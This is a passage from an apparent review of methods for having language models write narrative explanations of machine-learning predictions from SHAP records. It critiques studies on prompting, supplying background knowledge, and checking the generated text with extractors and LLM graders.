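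Zytek and colleagues also generated examples automatically, and call these bootstrapped examples. GPT-4o wrote new narratives, and a second language model, the Grader, scored them. A narrative became an example only if it got full marks for accuracy, completeness and fluency, and nearly full marks for conciseness.

They tested 13 prompts on 169 explanations of predictions about house prices, students, mushrooms and PDF files. The Grader scored three of the qualities in the table, and a formula based on word count scored conciseness. Every scale runs from 0 to 4.

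| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| 1 hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| 5 hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| 1 hand-written, 3 bootstrapped | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |
| 5 hand-written, 5 bootstrapped | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.91 | 3.98 |

The Grader marks accuracy as pass or fail, so a score of 3.29 means that about 82% of narratives passed. Every narrative passed when GPT-4o was shown no examples, and accuracy was lower in every setting with examples. Fluency and conciseness improved a lot with examples, but "fluency" here means similarity to the hand-written narratives, so showing those narratives to GPT-4o would be expected to raise it.

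Zytek and colleagues conclude that a small mix of examples works best, because one hand-written and three bootstrapped examples gave the highest total score. Their separate scores for each of the nine sets of narratives cast doubt on this. Those scores combine the two best settings, which use one hand-written example and either one or three bootstrapped ones. A plain average across the nine sets gives 3.2 for accuracy rather than the reported 3.8, and a total of 14.4 rather than about 15. These lower averages would place the two settings in the middle of those tested. The reported averages for these settings may have left out some of the harder sets.

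Bootstrapped examples seem to help a little when the prompt already has three or five hand-written ones, raising accuracy by 0.15 to 0.27 points. But the same Grader picked the examples and scored the results, so part of the gain may come from GPT-4o imitating whatever the Grader scores highly.

The lower accuracy has at least two causes, and only one of them is GPT-4o's writing. On one of the two PDF sets, no narrative passed. GPT-4o imitated the hand-written examples for that set, which use phrases such as "the large total size". But the record gives each file's size and no average, so neither GPT-4o nor the Grader could tell whether a file was large.

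The other cause is mistakes by the Grader. It failed a narrative that said a lack of odour and broad gills made a mushroom more likely to be poisonous, although this matched the SHAP values. The examples therefore probably do less harm than the table suggests.

A builder who uses examples should check them against the record as carefully as any output. One of the hand-written student narratives contains the claim that "male students tend to be more likely to fail". The SHAP values for one student show only how that student's sex affected the predictive model's output, so they don't support a claim about male students in general. A language model that copies the narrative's style may also make this kind of generalisation.

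### Which choices matter most

The experiments so far varied only the prompt, or compared a few language models. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, varied four things at once. They had predictive models forecast a French household's weekly electricity use, and generated 660 explanations for lay readers, each with at most 200 words and six bullet points. The four factors were:

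- the predictive model: XGBoost and random forest, which combine many decision trees, a small neural network, and SARIMAX, a classical statistical model for time series
- the record: SHAP values, values from LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one case), or no such values
- the language model: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, or the much smaller Llama-3-8B
- the prompt: eight strategies, from plain instructions to having the language model criticise and rewrite its own draft

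Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored every text from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance to lay readers, relevance to experts, and helpfulness for judging how reliable the forecast is. The next table shows how much of the variation in each score each factor accounts for, measured by ω² (omega squared), where 0.20 means about 20%. The figures for the predictive model and the record exclude SARIMAX.

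| Factor | Accuracy | Lay relevance | Expert relevance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Prompt | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Predictive model | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Record | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The choice of language model mattered most on every score. On accuracy, the difference came almost entirely from the small model, Llama-3-8B, which averaged 4.18, against 4.73 for GPT-4o and 4.71 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 was well ahead of GPT-4o on the other three scores, but it was also one of the two judges. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the two judges' scores, which limits but doesn't remove any preference a judge has for its own style. All three language models are old, so the ranking is less useful than the finding that a weak language model can lower scores more than a clumsy prompt can.

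The predictive model's effect on lay relevance may be partly an artefact. XGBoost made the best forecasts of the three and got the highest score. The language model received each predictive model's error figures, and the judges rated whether a text helped a lay reader understand and trust the forecast. A text that accurately reported large errors could therefore score lower because it gave the reader less reason to trust the forecast.

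Plain instructions did nearly as well as any more elaborate prompt. The best strategy, self-consistency, has the language model write seven drafts and merge them. It averaged 4.44 against 4.35 for plain instructions, but used about seven times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The best prompt also depended heavily on the language model, so a strategy that works well with one may not work as well with another.

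Examples lowered accuracy here as well, from 4.70 with plain instructions to 4.33 with the same instructions plus four examples. The examples came from other domains, such as weekly sales at a supermarket in Madrid. Helpfulness rose from 4.36 to 4.53, perhaps because the examples show how to turn an error figure into advice about how far to trust a forecast. Together with Explingo's results, this suggests using examples to set the style and length, and rechecking accuracy after adding them.

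Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that chain-of-thought prompting, in which the language model reasons step by step before it answers, makes explanations worse. Their averages don't clearly show this, because they left DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest scores, out of the chain-of-thought conditions on the grounds that it reasons by default. The other two language models averaged about 4.10 across all the strategies they used and 4.17 when simply asked to think step by step. Their accuracy with that simple request was 4.71, about as high as any strategy reached. Only the version that combined step-by-step reasoning with examples did badly.

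The plain prompt doesn't ask for outside knowledge, but the language model added some anyway. For the sample explanation in Lukassen and colleagues' paper, the record shows only that the week of the year lowered the forecast by about 8 kWh and that a public holiday raised it by about 3 kWh. The language model added that autumn weather may reduce the need for heating and cooling, and that people spend more time at home on holidays. A builder who wants no background statements evidently has to forbid them explicitly and then check whether the language model complied.

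### Writing with and without a record

The record accounts for almost none of the variation in those scores, so it may be unnecessary. Accuracy averaged 4.49 for texts without SHAP or LIME values, 4.53 with SHAP and 4.57 with LIME, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Only expert relevance improved reliably, by less than 0.2 points.

"Accuracy" in this study means agreement with the information the language model received. The judges were told not to penalise a text for omitting information that wasn't in the prompt. Even without SHAP values, the prompt included an instruction to explain why the predictive model had made its forecast, so the language model had to guess from the feature values. If it guessed that last week's consumption was the main driver, a judge who also lacked the SHAP values couldn't tell whether that was true. So although the judges scored guessed explanations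 about as highly as computed ones, the scores don't measure whether the guesses were right.

The exercise study contains a smaller comparison of the same kind. For its one-sided explanations, GPT-4 received no contrast option and no lists of advantages. Its instructions were to include only aspects that the expert would recognise as beneficial for the character, and to omit any on which the exercise might not be optimal. The prompt did not show how the exercise had scored, so GPT-4 could only guess which aspects to include.

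In Natalie's case, the language model wrote that pilates "significantly helps in building muscle strength". With the contrastive record, it had written that resistance training may be better for muscle. Pilates may well build some muscle, but the one-sided claim is still a guess about why the scoring function chose pilates, despite the word "strictly" in the instruction. An instruction to mention only the real reasons can't work unless the record contains them.

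Neither comparison measures how many false statements about the predictive model are prevented by giving the language model a record. One could measure this by generating explanations for the same cases with and without SHAP values, and checking the stated directions of the features' effects in both sets against those values. Lukassen and colleagues already have both sets of texts and the SHAP values for the same forecasts.

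A record also has to be in a form the language model can use. In place of SHAP or LIME values, the prompts for SARIMAX included the full statistical summary of the fitted model, with its coefficients and standard errors. The resulting texts scored 4.12 on helpfulness, lower than texts about the other predictive models when the prompts gave no reasons for the predictions (4.29 to 4.54). Lukassen and colleagues suggest that language models may have seen fewer plain-language explanations of such coefficients in training, though they haven't tested this.

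The same difficulty comes up in chess, where engines choose excellent moves but can't explain them, and language models write fluent commentary but lack the chess knowledge to make it accurate. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) notes that earlier systems passed an engine's decision process directly to a language model, which could not easily interpret it. The paper's proposed system instead passes on concepts that a human player would recognise, such as king safety. The contrast step does much the same for Natalie.

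## Supplying background knowledge

Readers often need facts that the record lacks. In the weight-loss example from Buçinca and colleagues, readers needed to know that cardio helps with weight loss, that running is a cardio exercise and that pilates isn't.

### The links on either side of the record

The predictive model uses a few concepts, while the character's description and the exercise names are in everyday language. The fact "Cardio benefits weight loss" connects the concepts to the description, which mentions weight but not cardio. The facts about running and pilates connect the concepts to the options.

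The record ranks running above pilates for cardio, but that doesn't establish whether pilates is a cardio exercise. Running would also rank higher if both were cardio exercises and running were the better one.

The system does contain this knowledge in another form, because Buçinca and colleagues labelled every exercise with the goals it serves. They note that turning a goal such as losing weight into the model's concepts takes domain knowledge, so someone has to decide that this character gets a 1 for cardio. The builder could also copy these labels, like the one for group exercise, into the record so that code can check the links.

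A match with the labels shows only that the system counts running as cardio, not that running is cardio. For explaining a recommendation, knowing how the system classifies an exercise is arguably more useful. Suppose someone had mistakenly labelled boxing as useless for cardio. A language model working from memory would write that boxing is good cardio, which would hide the system's mistake. With the label in the record, the text would repeat the mistake, and a reader who boxes might notice it.

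### How much room the record leaves

Buçinca and colleagues argue that GPT-4 has little room to invent facts. This argument is weaker for background statements, because the fixed options and concepts determine only what the statements are about. GPT-4 has to write about running, pilates, cardio and weight loss, so it can't digress into joint pain. But it could still write that running burns fat only after the first half hour, or that pilates has no effect on heart rate, and either claim would fit the prompt.

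The evidence that GPT-4's explanations were accurate is weak. After several rounds of changes to the prompts, the paper's first author read the explanations for every character in the experiment. She reports that GPT-4 sometimes mixed up indoor and outdoor preferences, but she found no other major hallucinations. Anyone can catch that mix-up by rereading the character's description, but she may have missed false claims about muscles, because a reviewer has to know exercise science to catch those and the team's kinesiology expert was a different author.

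Buçinca and colleagues doubt that the approach will carry over to expert domains, where the language model may lack the nuance to fill the gaps. In their imagined example, a clinician has Medication B in mind, but the system recommends Medication A because it is less likely to interact with the patient's other drugs. The record might contain only the fact that A is better on drug interactions. To make this useful, the language model would have to add which drugs interact and what happens when they do. That gap is much larger than the one filled by "running is cardio", and a mistake could harm the patient. A newer language model than GPT-4 would probably get more of this right, but not because of the constraint on options and concepts.

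### Scoring statements by how likely they sound

Checking background statements first requires separating them from the rest of the text. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call these statements assumptions and use the same extractor for them as for ranks and directions. For each feature, the extractor writes one sentence stating the general claim that the narrative relies on, or "None" if there isn't one. From the football narrative, it extracted the claim that scoring goals is a key factor in a team's performance.

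They then score each sentence by its perplexity, which measures how unlikely a language model finds a string of text:

PPL = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the language model assigns to one token given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. A higher value means a more surprising sentence.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues argue that using one language model to judge another's claims isn't circular, because the scoring model sees each sentence on its own. Suppose a misleading SHAP table suggests that exercise is bad for people. The language model that writes the narrative has to make sense of the table, so it may write that exercise is unhealthy. Without the table, that claim looks odd. Llama-3 8B, a small open language model, gives "Exercise is unhealthy" almost three times the perplexity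 of "Exercise is healthy".

The score did well in a first test. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues took 50 extracted assumptions, dropped three that only restated the data, and rewrote the other 47 by hand to make them less reasonable. Perplexity rose for 42 of them and fell slightly for the other five. The largest fall was for a claim about how an active social life affects a student's grades, and both versions of that claim are easy to defend.

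Perplexity did much worse on assumptions from whole narratives. The next table compares narratives from genuine SHAP tables with narratives from the altered tables described in the previous section, which reversed every sign and the order of the features. If perplexity detected unreasonable assumptions, it should be higher for the altered tables in every row. The ranges cover four runs, scored with Llama-3 8B.

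| Language model that wrote the narrative | Perplexity, genuine tables | Change with altered tables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 to 103 | −7 to +13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 to 88 | −1 to +14 |
| Llama-3 70B | 85 to 93 | −18 to −12 |
| Mistral Large | 74 to 85 | −16 to −4 |

For two of the four language models, the assumptions became less surprising when the tables made less sense. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that language models tend to produce plausible text, so the reason they give for a reversed sign isn't simply the opposite of the sensible reason. The models also changed some reversed signs back, and would then have given sensible reasons for those features.

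The formula suggests another cause, which is that the n-th root averages over every token, so one unlikely word has less effect in a longer sentence. If "Exercise is unhealthy" is three tokens long, a threefold perplexity means the whole sentence is about 25 times less likely than its opposite. Most assumptions are longer. In a 20-token sentence, one equally unlikely word would raise the perplexity by only about 17%, for example from 85 to 100. Averages for different language models already differ by more than that on genuine tables. The test with 47 sentences avoided this problem by comparing each sentence with a reworded copy, but in practice a checker has only one version of each sentence.

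Perplexity also doesn't measure truth, since a popular misconception gets a low score and a true but surprising finding gets a high one. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues recommend treating a high score as a reason to look more closely, and not relying on the score alone.

### When the record contradicts common belief

Even when the language models kept a reversed direction, the prompt required them to suggest a reason for it. In the student data, they might have to explain why a student who has failed more classes is more likely to pass. A fluent language model can always produce a reason, such as that these students take the course more seriously the next time. The record doesn't support it, but judging by the perplexity scores, it will sound about as ordinary as a true one.

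Real tables also contain effects that are hard to explain. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) presents a Python package that sends SHAP values and plots to a GPT model, along with optional notes from the developer. In the paper's example, a predictive model gives a patient a 76% probability of liver disease, and the patient's cholesterol level of 3.09 raises the prediction slightly. GPT-4o reported the direction of the effect and added that the value "needs further context to interpret fully". This is a good way to handle an effect that the language model can't explain.

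GPT-4o wasn't consistent about this. In the same text, the patient's level of the enzyme cholinesterase, 5.75, also raises the prediction slightly, and GPT-4o explained that a low level can indicate liver problems. Unless the developer had written a normal range into the notes, GPT-4o had no basis in the record for implying that 5.75 is low. It may have assumed the level was low because that would explain the SHAP value.

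Code could catch many of these cases before the language model starts writing. An expert would note the expected direction of each feature's effect. If a high value should raise the risk, the feature's SHAP value should be positive for a patient above the average and negative for a patient below it. When the sign doesn't match, the code can add a note to the record that the effect is unexpected and that the text should give no reason for it.

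### Where the background can come from

In the studies so far, background knowledge mostly came from what the language model learned in training. A builder can also provide documents, a knowledge graph or a list of approved statements, or leave background out. The next table shows how these options apply to the three facts about running and pilates.

| Source | Running is cardio | Pilates isn't | Cardio helps with weight loss |
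|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Probably right, but nothing to check it against | Same | Same |
| Retrieved documents | Easy to find | Harder, since few texts list what an exercise isn't | Easy to find, perhaps with conditions attached |
| Graph of categories | A link from running to cardio | Only a missing link | Needs another type of link |
| Approved list | One entry | One entry | One entry |
| None | Left out | Left out | Left out |

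A language model can supply background on any topic from memory, without an extra source, but a statement that is true in general can mislead about a particular case. In the liver example, GPT-4o wrote that the patient's high level of GGT, another enzyme, was "possibly due to alcohol use". Alcohol can raise GGT, but the dataset consists of blood donors and people with hepatitis C, so if the prediction is right, the virus is the more obvious explanation. A patient who reads this text might wonder why they are suspected of drinking, although alcohol use isn't among the system's inputs.

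Plausible text can also have little support from medical guidelines. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), a language model's explanations for 14 intensive-care cases averaged 0.671 for plausibility and 0.143 for grounding in guidelines. Plausibility is therefore a poor substitute for checking a source, although 14 cases are few and a low grounding score doesn't necessarily mean that the statements were false.

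A developer using ContextualSHAP can supply notes with a readable name and description for each feature and the purpose of the predictive model, so the language model has less to guess. If the developer leaves them blank, the package prompts the language model to interpret the feature names itself. The package also adds a fixed note on how to read a SHAP plot, because ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the individual case. Dwiyanti and colleagues asked five laypeople and two doctors to rate the results. The laypeople gave text written with the developer's notes an average of 3.28 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for text written from a bare request to explain the plot. The questions were about how clear and relevant the explanation felt, so the ratings don't show whether the background was true.

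#### Retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the prompt. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to explain predictions of whether a patient with acute heart failure will die in hospital. The language model receives the SHAP values, the patient's clinical notes, information from the medical terminology SNOMED CT, and clinical knowledge compiled by hand, which covers thresholds, expected directions and how to interpret each value.

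NEURON's explanations scored 0.807 on measures meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.558 for SHAP-based explanations. Unlike the SHAP-based explanations, NEURON's are written in prose, draw on the patient's notes and use retrieved knowledge, so the scores don't show how much retrieval alone contributes. Measuring that would require comparing NEURON with a language model that writes from the same SHAP values and notes but relies on its memory for background knowledge.

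The language model may also ignore the background knowledge it is given. Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, point out that language models tend to favour what they learned in training over external sources that contradict it. A model is therefore least likely to use a retrieved passage when the passage would correct an error, which is when it is most needed.

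A search can also find the wrong passage. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) describes a system that writes chest X-ray reports using reports on similar images. In 24 of 28 cases, the search matched a normal X-ray with an abnormal one, because the similarity measure mostly reflected anatomy and how the image was taken. The language model then copied the abnormal finding into the report, often word for word. Similarly, if a presentation layer looked up similar patients or customers, facts about them could end up in the text as case statements. It seems safer to search for the concepts in the record, such as "cardio" and "weight loss", and to keep other people's cases out of the collection.

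Retrieval can also come after writing. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a language model first answers questions about heart disease from memory, and the system then looks up each claim in the guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology. This makes it easier to see which passage supports which claim than when answering and lookup happen in a single step. The paper warns, however, that if a language model does the checking and people treat its judgments as correct, its mistakes will pass unnoticed into all later measurements.

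#### Knowledge graphs and approved lists

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between concepts. The graph that Chandrasekaran and colleagues build from SNOMED CT consists of "is-a" links, which place each medical term under a broader one. A similar graph for exercise could confirm that running is a cardio exercise, but not that cardio helps with weight loss, which is a claim about an effect rather than a category. Whether it could confirm that pilates isn't cardio depends on how complete it is, since a missing link may only mean that nobody has added it yet. These limits may be one reason to use compiled knowledge alongside the graph, as NEURON does.

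A list of approved statements is the strictest source that still provides background. Experts write or review every statement in advance, and the language model may use only those. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, come close to this with XstrAI, a system that explains predictions of diabetes and stroke. For each case, a fixed card contains the prediction, the SHAP values, an interpretation of each feature, and rules against claims about causes, diagnosis, prognosis and treatment. Patients, clinicians and data scientists get different texts based on the same card. Another language model reviews each text and is supposed to reject anything the card doesn't support.

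Their automatic content checks compare the values, directions and ranks in a text with the card. The checks don't cover background statements, so it is unclear how often these statements went beyond the approved interpretations.

The list can be short for a small task. The exercise study offered seven exercises and described each in six terms. That makes 42 statements, such as "pilates is not a cardio exercise", plus a few that link everyday goals to concepts. An expert could review these in an afternoon. All 59 exercises that Buçinca and colleagues collected would need 354 statements, and code could draft most of them from the existing labels.

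A similar list is possible for SHAP tables. The predictive model in NEURON has 18 features, and each can have a high or low value and a positive or negative SHAP value, which makes 72 combinations. About half of them would go against expectations and could simply be marked that way. Features such as heart rate, where both very high and very low values are worrying, would need more than four entries.

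Lists work less well when the options are open-ended, as with films or job applicants, because nobody can write a statement for each one. Somebody also has to revise the lists when guidelines change.

#### No background at all

Leaving out background removes one source of invented facts, provided the language model follows the instruction to omit it. This probably suits experts best. The two doctors who tested ContextualSHAP rated text with the developer's notes only slightly above the generic text, 4.2 against 3.9, and said they valued concise and focused explanations over elaboration. Two doctors aren't much evidence, but it makes sense that someone who already knows what GGT is would rather not read an explanation of it. The laypeople in the exercise study, however, often needed the background.

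### Marking background as background

A true background statement can still give a false impression of why the system made its choice. Maes and colleagues illustrate this with an invented film recommender that uses collaborative filtering, which means it recommends what people with similar tastes have liked. It suggests *The Bourne Identity* to a fan of James Bond. An explanation that recommends the film "because it is an action movie with a spy protagonist" describes the film correctly, but the word "because" makes it a false statement about the model, which did not use the plot.

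Natalie's text has the same problem, because a reader could easily conclude from it that the system had considered muscle elasticity.

A text can avoid this by separating the system's reasons from background knowledge. One sentence could state that pilates scores higher than resistance training on flexibility, which is one of Natalie's goals. The next could add, as general background, that pilates involves a lot of stretching. A smaller font, a box or a link to the source would also work. The builder would need to ask the language model for two entries per concept, one for the system's reason and one for background. The prompt in the exercise study already specifies a separate entry for each concept, so this would be a small change.

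The language model might still put a statement in the wrong entry. If the background comes from an approved list, code can insert the sentences instead, so the marking is correct by design.

Readers' responses are harder to predict. Maes and colleagues report that labelling explanations as AI-generated consistently reduces trust. They also cite two large experiments in which labels made people less likely to believe misleading AI-generated content, though the effect depended a lot on the label. A label on the whole text casts doubt on everything in it, including model statements that code has already compared with the record. Marking individual sentences could limit the doubt to those that warrant it. But readers who learn that marked sentences are less certain will probably trust the unmarked ones more, including any background statement left unmarked by mistake.

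## Checking the text against the record

An automatic check produced the scores for rank, direction and value in the comparison of short and long prompts. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use a second language model, the extractor, to turn each finished narrative back into a small table. Ordinary code can then compare the table with the record, which it couldn't do with prose.

### From prose back to a table

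The check has three steps:

1. The extractor receives the narrative, a description of the dataset and the prediction task, and the names and descriptions of all the features in the data. It doesn't receive the SHAP table.
2. For each feature in the narrative, the extractor returns a rank (0 for the most important), a sign (+1 if the feature pushed the prediction towards class 1, −1 if it pushed it away) and the feature's value.
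3. Code looks up the same three items in the record and counts the matches.

The extractor doesn't see the table, so it can't copy the right answers or read a vague sentence as matching them. It gets the full list of features, because a list of only the four in the record would reveal which features belong in the narrative.

He and Martens publish their version of the extractor's prompt. It allows "None" for a value if the narrative contains only a word such as "many" or "often". It doesn't allow "None" for a sign or a rank, so the extractor has to give a sign even when the narrative mentions a feature without making its direction clear. For goals scored, it will probably answer that goals helped. That answer is usually right, so the narrative gets credit for a direction it never made clear. A third answer, "unclear", would let the code count vague sentences separately from wrong ones.

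The code calculates three scores, rank accuracy, sign accuracy and value accuracy, all with the same formula:

accuracy = m / (n − u)

Here n is the number of features the extractor found in the narrative, u is the number of those for which it found nothing to compare, and m is the number of matches. The denominator is the number of claims the code could check. Ranks and signs always have an entry, so u only matters for values. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leave out unstated values because they don't want to push the language model into filling its text with numbers.

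Rank and sign accuracy cover model statements, while value accuracy covers case statements.

### A worked example

The student narrative that He and Martens present covers four features and contains the three mistakes described earlier: a wrong value for going out, a reversed direction for weekend drinking, and swapped ranks for going out and past failures. If the narrative gives a number for all four features, the scores are as follows.

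| Feature | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going out | Wrong | Right | Wrong (5, not 4) |
| Past failures | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Weekend drinking | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Fourth feature | Right | Right | Right |
| Accuracy | 2/4 = 50% | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |

Vaguer wording can lower or raise value accuracy. If the narrative gave numbers only for going out and past failures, u would be 2, and the same single mistake would lower value accuracy to 50% (1/2). If the narrative instead said that the student "often" goes out and gave the other three numbers, value accuracy would rise to 100% (3/3). A language model can get a perfect score by leaving out the numbers it would have got wrong.

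He and Martens use a different formula, which counts an unstated value as correct and always divides by the number of features the narrative should cover. In the case with only two numbers, their formula gives 75% rather than 50%. For the same four features, it never gives a lower value accuracy than the other formula, so value accuracies from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

Rank accuracy counts any swap of two features as two errors, whichever features they are. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest Kendall's tau as a possible refinement. Tau is the number of feature pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. With four features, swapping two neighbours in the ranking reverses one of the six pairs, which gives a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Swapping the most and least important features reverses five pairs and gives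 about −0.67. Rank accuracy is 50% in both cases, although the second swap would mislead a reader far more.

Averages can also make a set of narratives look better than it is. In the 100 narratives that He and Martens start from, average rank accuracy is 90%, sign accuracy is 96% and value accuracy is 99%, but 31 narratives have at least one error. A loan applicant receives only one narrative, so the share of narratives without any error is probably more useful to report.

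### What the three scores leave out

A football narrative that correctly describes the two goals but leaves out the other three features still gets 100% on all three scores. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* therefore measures completeness separately, as the share of the most important features in the record that appear in the narrative. In this example, completeness would be 25%. The study also checks the predicted probability and the values of any less important features that the narrative mentions.

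The formula ignores invented features. If the narrative gave the referee's mood as a reason for the prediction, the code would find no such feature in the data and drop it from the calculation, so all three scores could still be 100%. This seems wrong, because an invented reason is a serious error and one of the easiest to detect once the extractor has listed it. The extractor may not list it, however, because it is told to use the exact feature names it was given. A builder should add a field for "reasons that match no feature" and count every entry as an error.

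Mentions of protected attributes that the predictive model never received need more care. It would be true to write that an applicant's sex played no part in the decision, but giving it as a reason would be inventing a fact. The fairness study records mentions of protected attributes separately from those of other features, but someone still has to check what each mention claims.

The extractor also ignores effect sizes and comparisons with the average. Rank, sign and value would all still match if a narrative described the two goals as raising the probability by 30 percentage points when the record gives 13, or described 8 attempts as "above average" when the average is 12.3. The record contains the figures needed to catch both errors, so the extractor would need only two more fields, one for the stated size of the effect and one for whether the narrative places the value above or below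 the average.

Background statements also go unscored, because the record contains nothing to compare them with. A narrative can therefore get perfect scores and still contain false claims about football, credit or medicine.

### How reliable extractors are

An extractor can cause a false alarm, where the code flags a correct narrative, or a miss, where the code passes a wrong one. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested for both errors, but only in ranks and signs.

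To test for misses, they had GPT-4o write 60 narratives from tables in which they had shuffled the SHAP values among the four features. They then compared the extractions with the original tables, and the check flagged all 60. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the check would catch a single reversed sign. A random shuffle of four values moves about three of them on average, so most of these narratives probably had several wrong ranks, and the extractor had to pick up only one for the check to flag the narrative. Even for errors this obvious, 60 out of 60 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%.

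To measure false alarms, the researchers ran the check on 60 narratives written by members of their own team. It flagged eight. Rereading showed that seven contained real mistakes or sentences too ambiguous to give a clear rank or direction, and that one was a false alarm. The researchers assumed the other 52 were correct because the first test had found no misses, which gives one false alarm among 53 correct narratives.

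Later studies rely on the first test. He and Martens cite it when they leave misses out of their analysis, and *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* cites it as evidence that misses don't happen. The fairness study's own test is better because it uses ordinary narratives rather than deliberately damaged ones. The researchers compared 100 randomly chosen narratives with their extractions by hand. They used Grok 4.20 as the extractor because language models tend to favour text from their own family, and none of the narratives were written by models from Grok's developer.

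| Result of the manual check | Narratives |
|---|---|
| Extraction fully correct | 94 |
| Wrong value | 3 |
| Wrong sign | 1 |
| Wrong choice of the three most important features | 1 |
| Missed the predicted probability | 1 |

Each extraction can contain ten or more items (three for each of the three main features, plus the probability), so the error rate per item is probably below 1%. That is good enough for comparing large groups of narratives, and the researchers also reread the narratives behind every significant difference they reported. It is less adequate for a system that has to decide whether to show a particular text to a particular person.

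#### Ambiguous ranks

Feature ranks cause much of the trouble. He and Martens show a football narrative in which possession "slightly improved" the team's odds and attempts on goal gave "a minor boost". It isn't obvious which effect is bigger, so a human reader would have to go by the order of the sentences. Another narrative has the features in the right order but introduces the last and least important one with "most critically". The extractor ranked that feature second, which matches neither its position nor its wording. He and Martens attribute this error to the narrative, which seems fair.

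The choice of extractor also affects the scores. He and Martens had five language models run extraction on the same 100 narratives, with five runs each. They set the temperature to zero, which makes the output as repeatable as possible.

| Score | Lowest average for an extractor | Highest average for an extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Rank accuracy | 86.3% | 91.1% |
| Sign accuracy | 94.7% | 96.4% |
| Value accuracy | 99.0% | 99.3% |

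The narratives were identical, so the differences come entirely from the extractors. Some extractors' results also varied between runs. Llama 3.3 70B's rank accuracy ranged from 84.7% to 87.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 90.5% every time. A gap of two or three points in rank accuracy between two systems therefore means little unless the same extractor measured both, preferably more than once.

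He and Martens tried to fix this by having all five language models extract each narrative and taking a majority vote. This reduced extraction mistakes in most set-ups. They then examined 18 cases in which the vote still went wrong with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the writer. In 14 of them, at least one extractor was right but was outvoted. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was right in 13 of the 18. In systems that had used it as their only extractor, adding weaker voters mostly made the results worse. He and Martens suggest running the best extractor several times instead, but they haven't tested this.

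Preventing the ambiguity would probably be simpler. Describing possession as "the second most important factor" makes the narrative easier for both an extractor and a person to interpret. A builder can ask for such phrases in the prompt, though they make the style somewhat worse.

#### When most alarms are false

When errors are rare, even a check with a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms relative to real ones. Suppose a good language model writes 1,000 narratives and 20 contain an error. A check that catches all 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 53 of the others will produce about 18 false alarms, so nearly half of the flagged narratives contain no error. As language models improve, this share will rise unless extractors improve too.

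He and Martens used the check to drive repeated revisions of the 100 narratives with each of the five language models. At the end, 27 of the 500 results still had a flag, and after reading them the researchers attributed 23 of the 27 to extraction mistakes. This is an extreme case, because revision had removed most of the real errors and the remaining flags were bound to include many false ones. Still, counting every flag as an error would have badly overestimated the number of wrong narratives.

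### Asking a language model for a grade

Zytek and colleagues scored their narratives with Explingo's Grader. It gives GPT-4o the record, the narrative and a rubric, and GPT-4o grades accuracy and completeness without the extraction step.

| Criterion | Raw scale | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 or 1 | Everything the narrative takes from the record is correct, even if it omits some of it |
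| Completeness | 0, 1 or 2 | All features appear, with their values and directions; a missing feature gives 0 |
| Fluency | 0 to 4 | The style matches up to five hand-written examples |
| Conciseness | 0 to 4 | The word count stays within a set limit per feature; twice the limit gives 0 |

The Grader measures completeness more strictly than the fairness study, which counts a feature if the narrative mentions it. A narrative that names every feature but leaves out one value would score 100% in the fairness study and get half marks from the Grader.

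Zytek and colleagues multiply accuracy by four and completeness by two, so each criterion contributes up to 4 points to a total of 16. A false narrative can get 12 points if it is complete, short and in the right style. With the shortest prompt and no examples, GPT-4o's narratives all got full marks for accuracy and completeness, but their total averaged only 11.3 because they were long and their style didn't match. It would make more sense to require accuracy of every narrative and compare only the accurate ones on style and length. Users of Explingo can change the weights and reject narratives below a threshold, but a threshold on the total would have the same flaw.

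#### Agreement with people

To check the Grader's marks, Zytek and colleagues assembled and hand-graded 50 pairs of records and narratives for accuracy and another 50 for completeness. They deliberately put an error in 16 of the narratives in the accuracy set, half of them in a value and half in a direction. The Grader caught 15 of the 16 and passed 33 of the 34 accurate narratives, matching the hand grades 96% of the time. Agreement on completeness was also 96%.

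These figures are probably too high for new material, because Zytek and colleagues used the same pairs to adjust the Grader's prompt until agreement reached at least 95%. A fresh set of pairs would give a fairer estimate.

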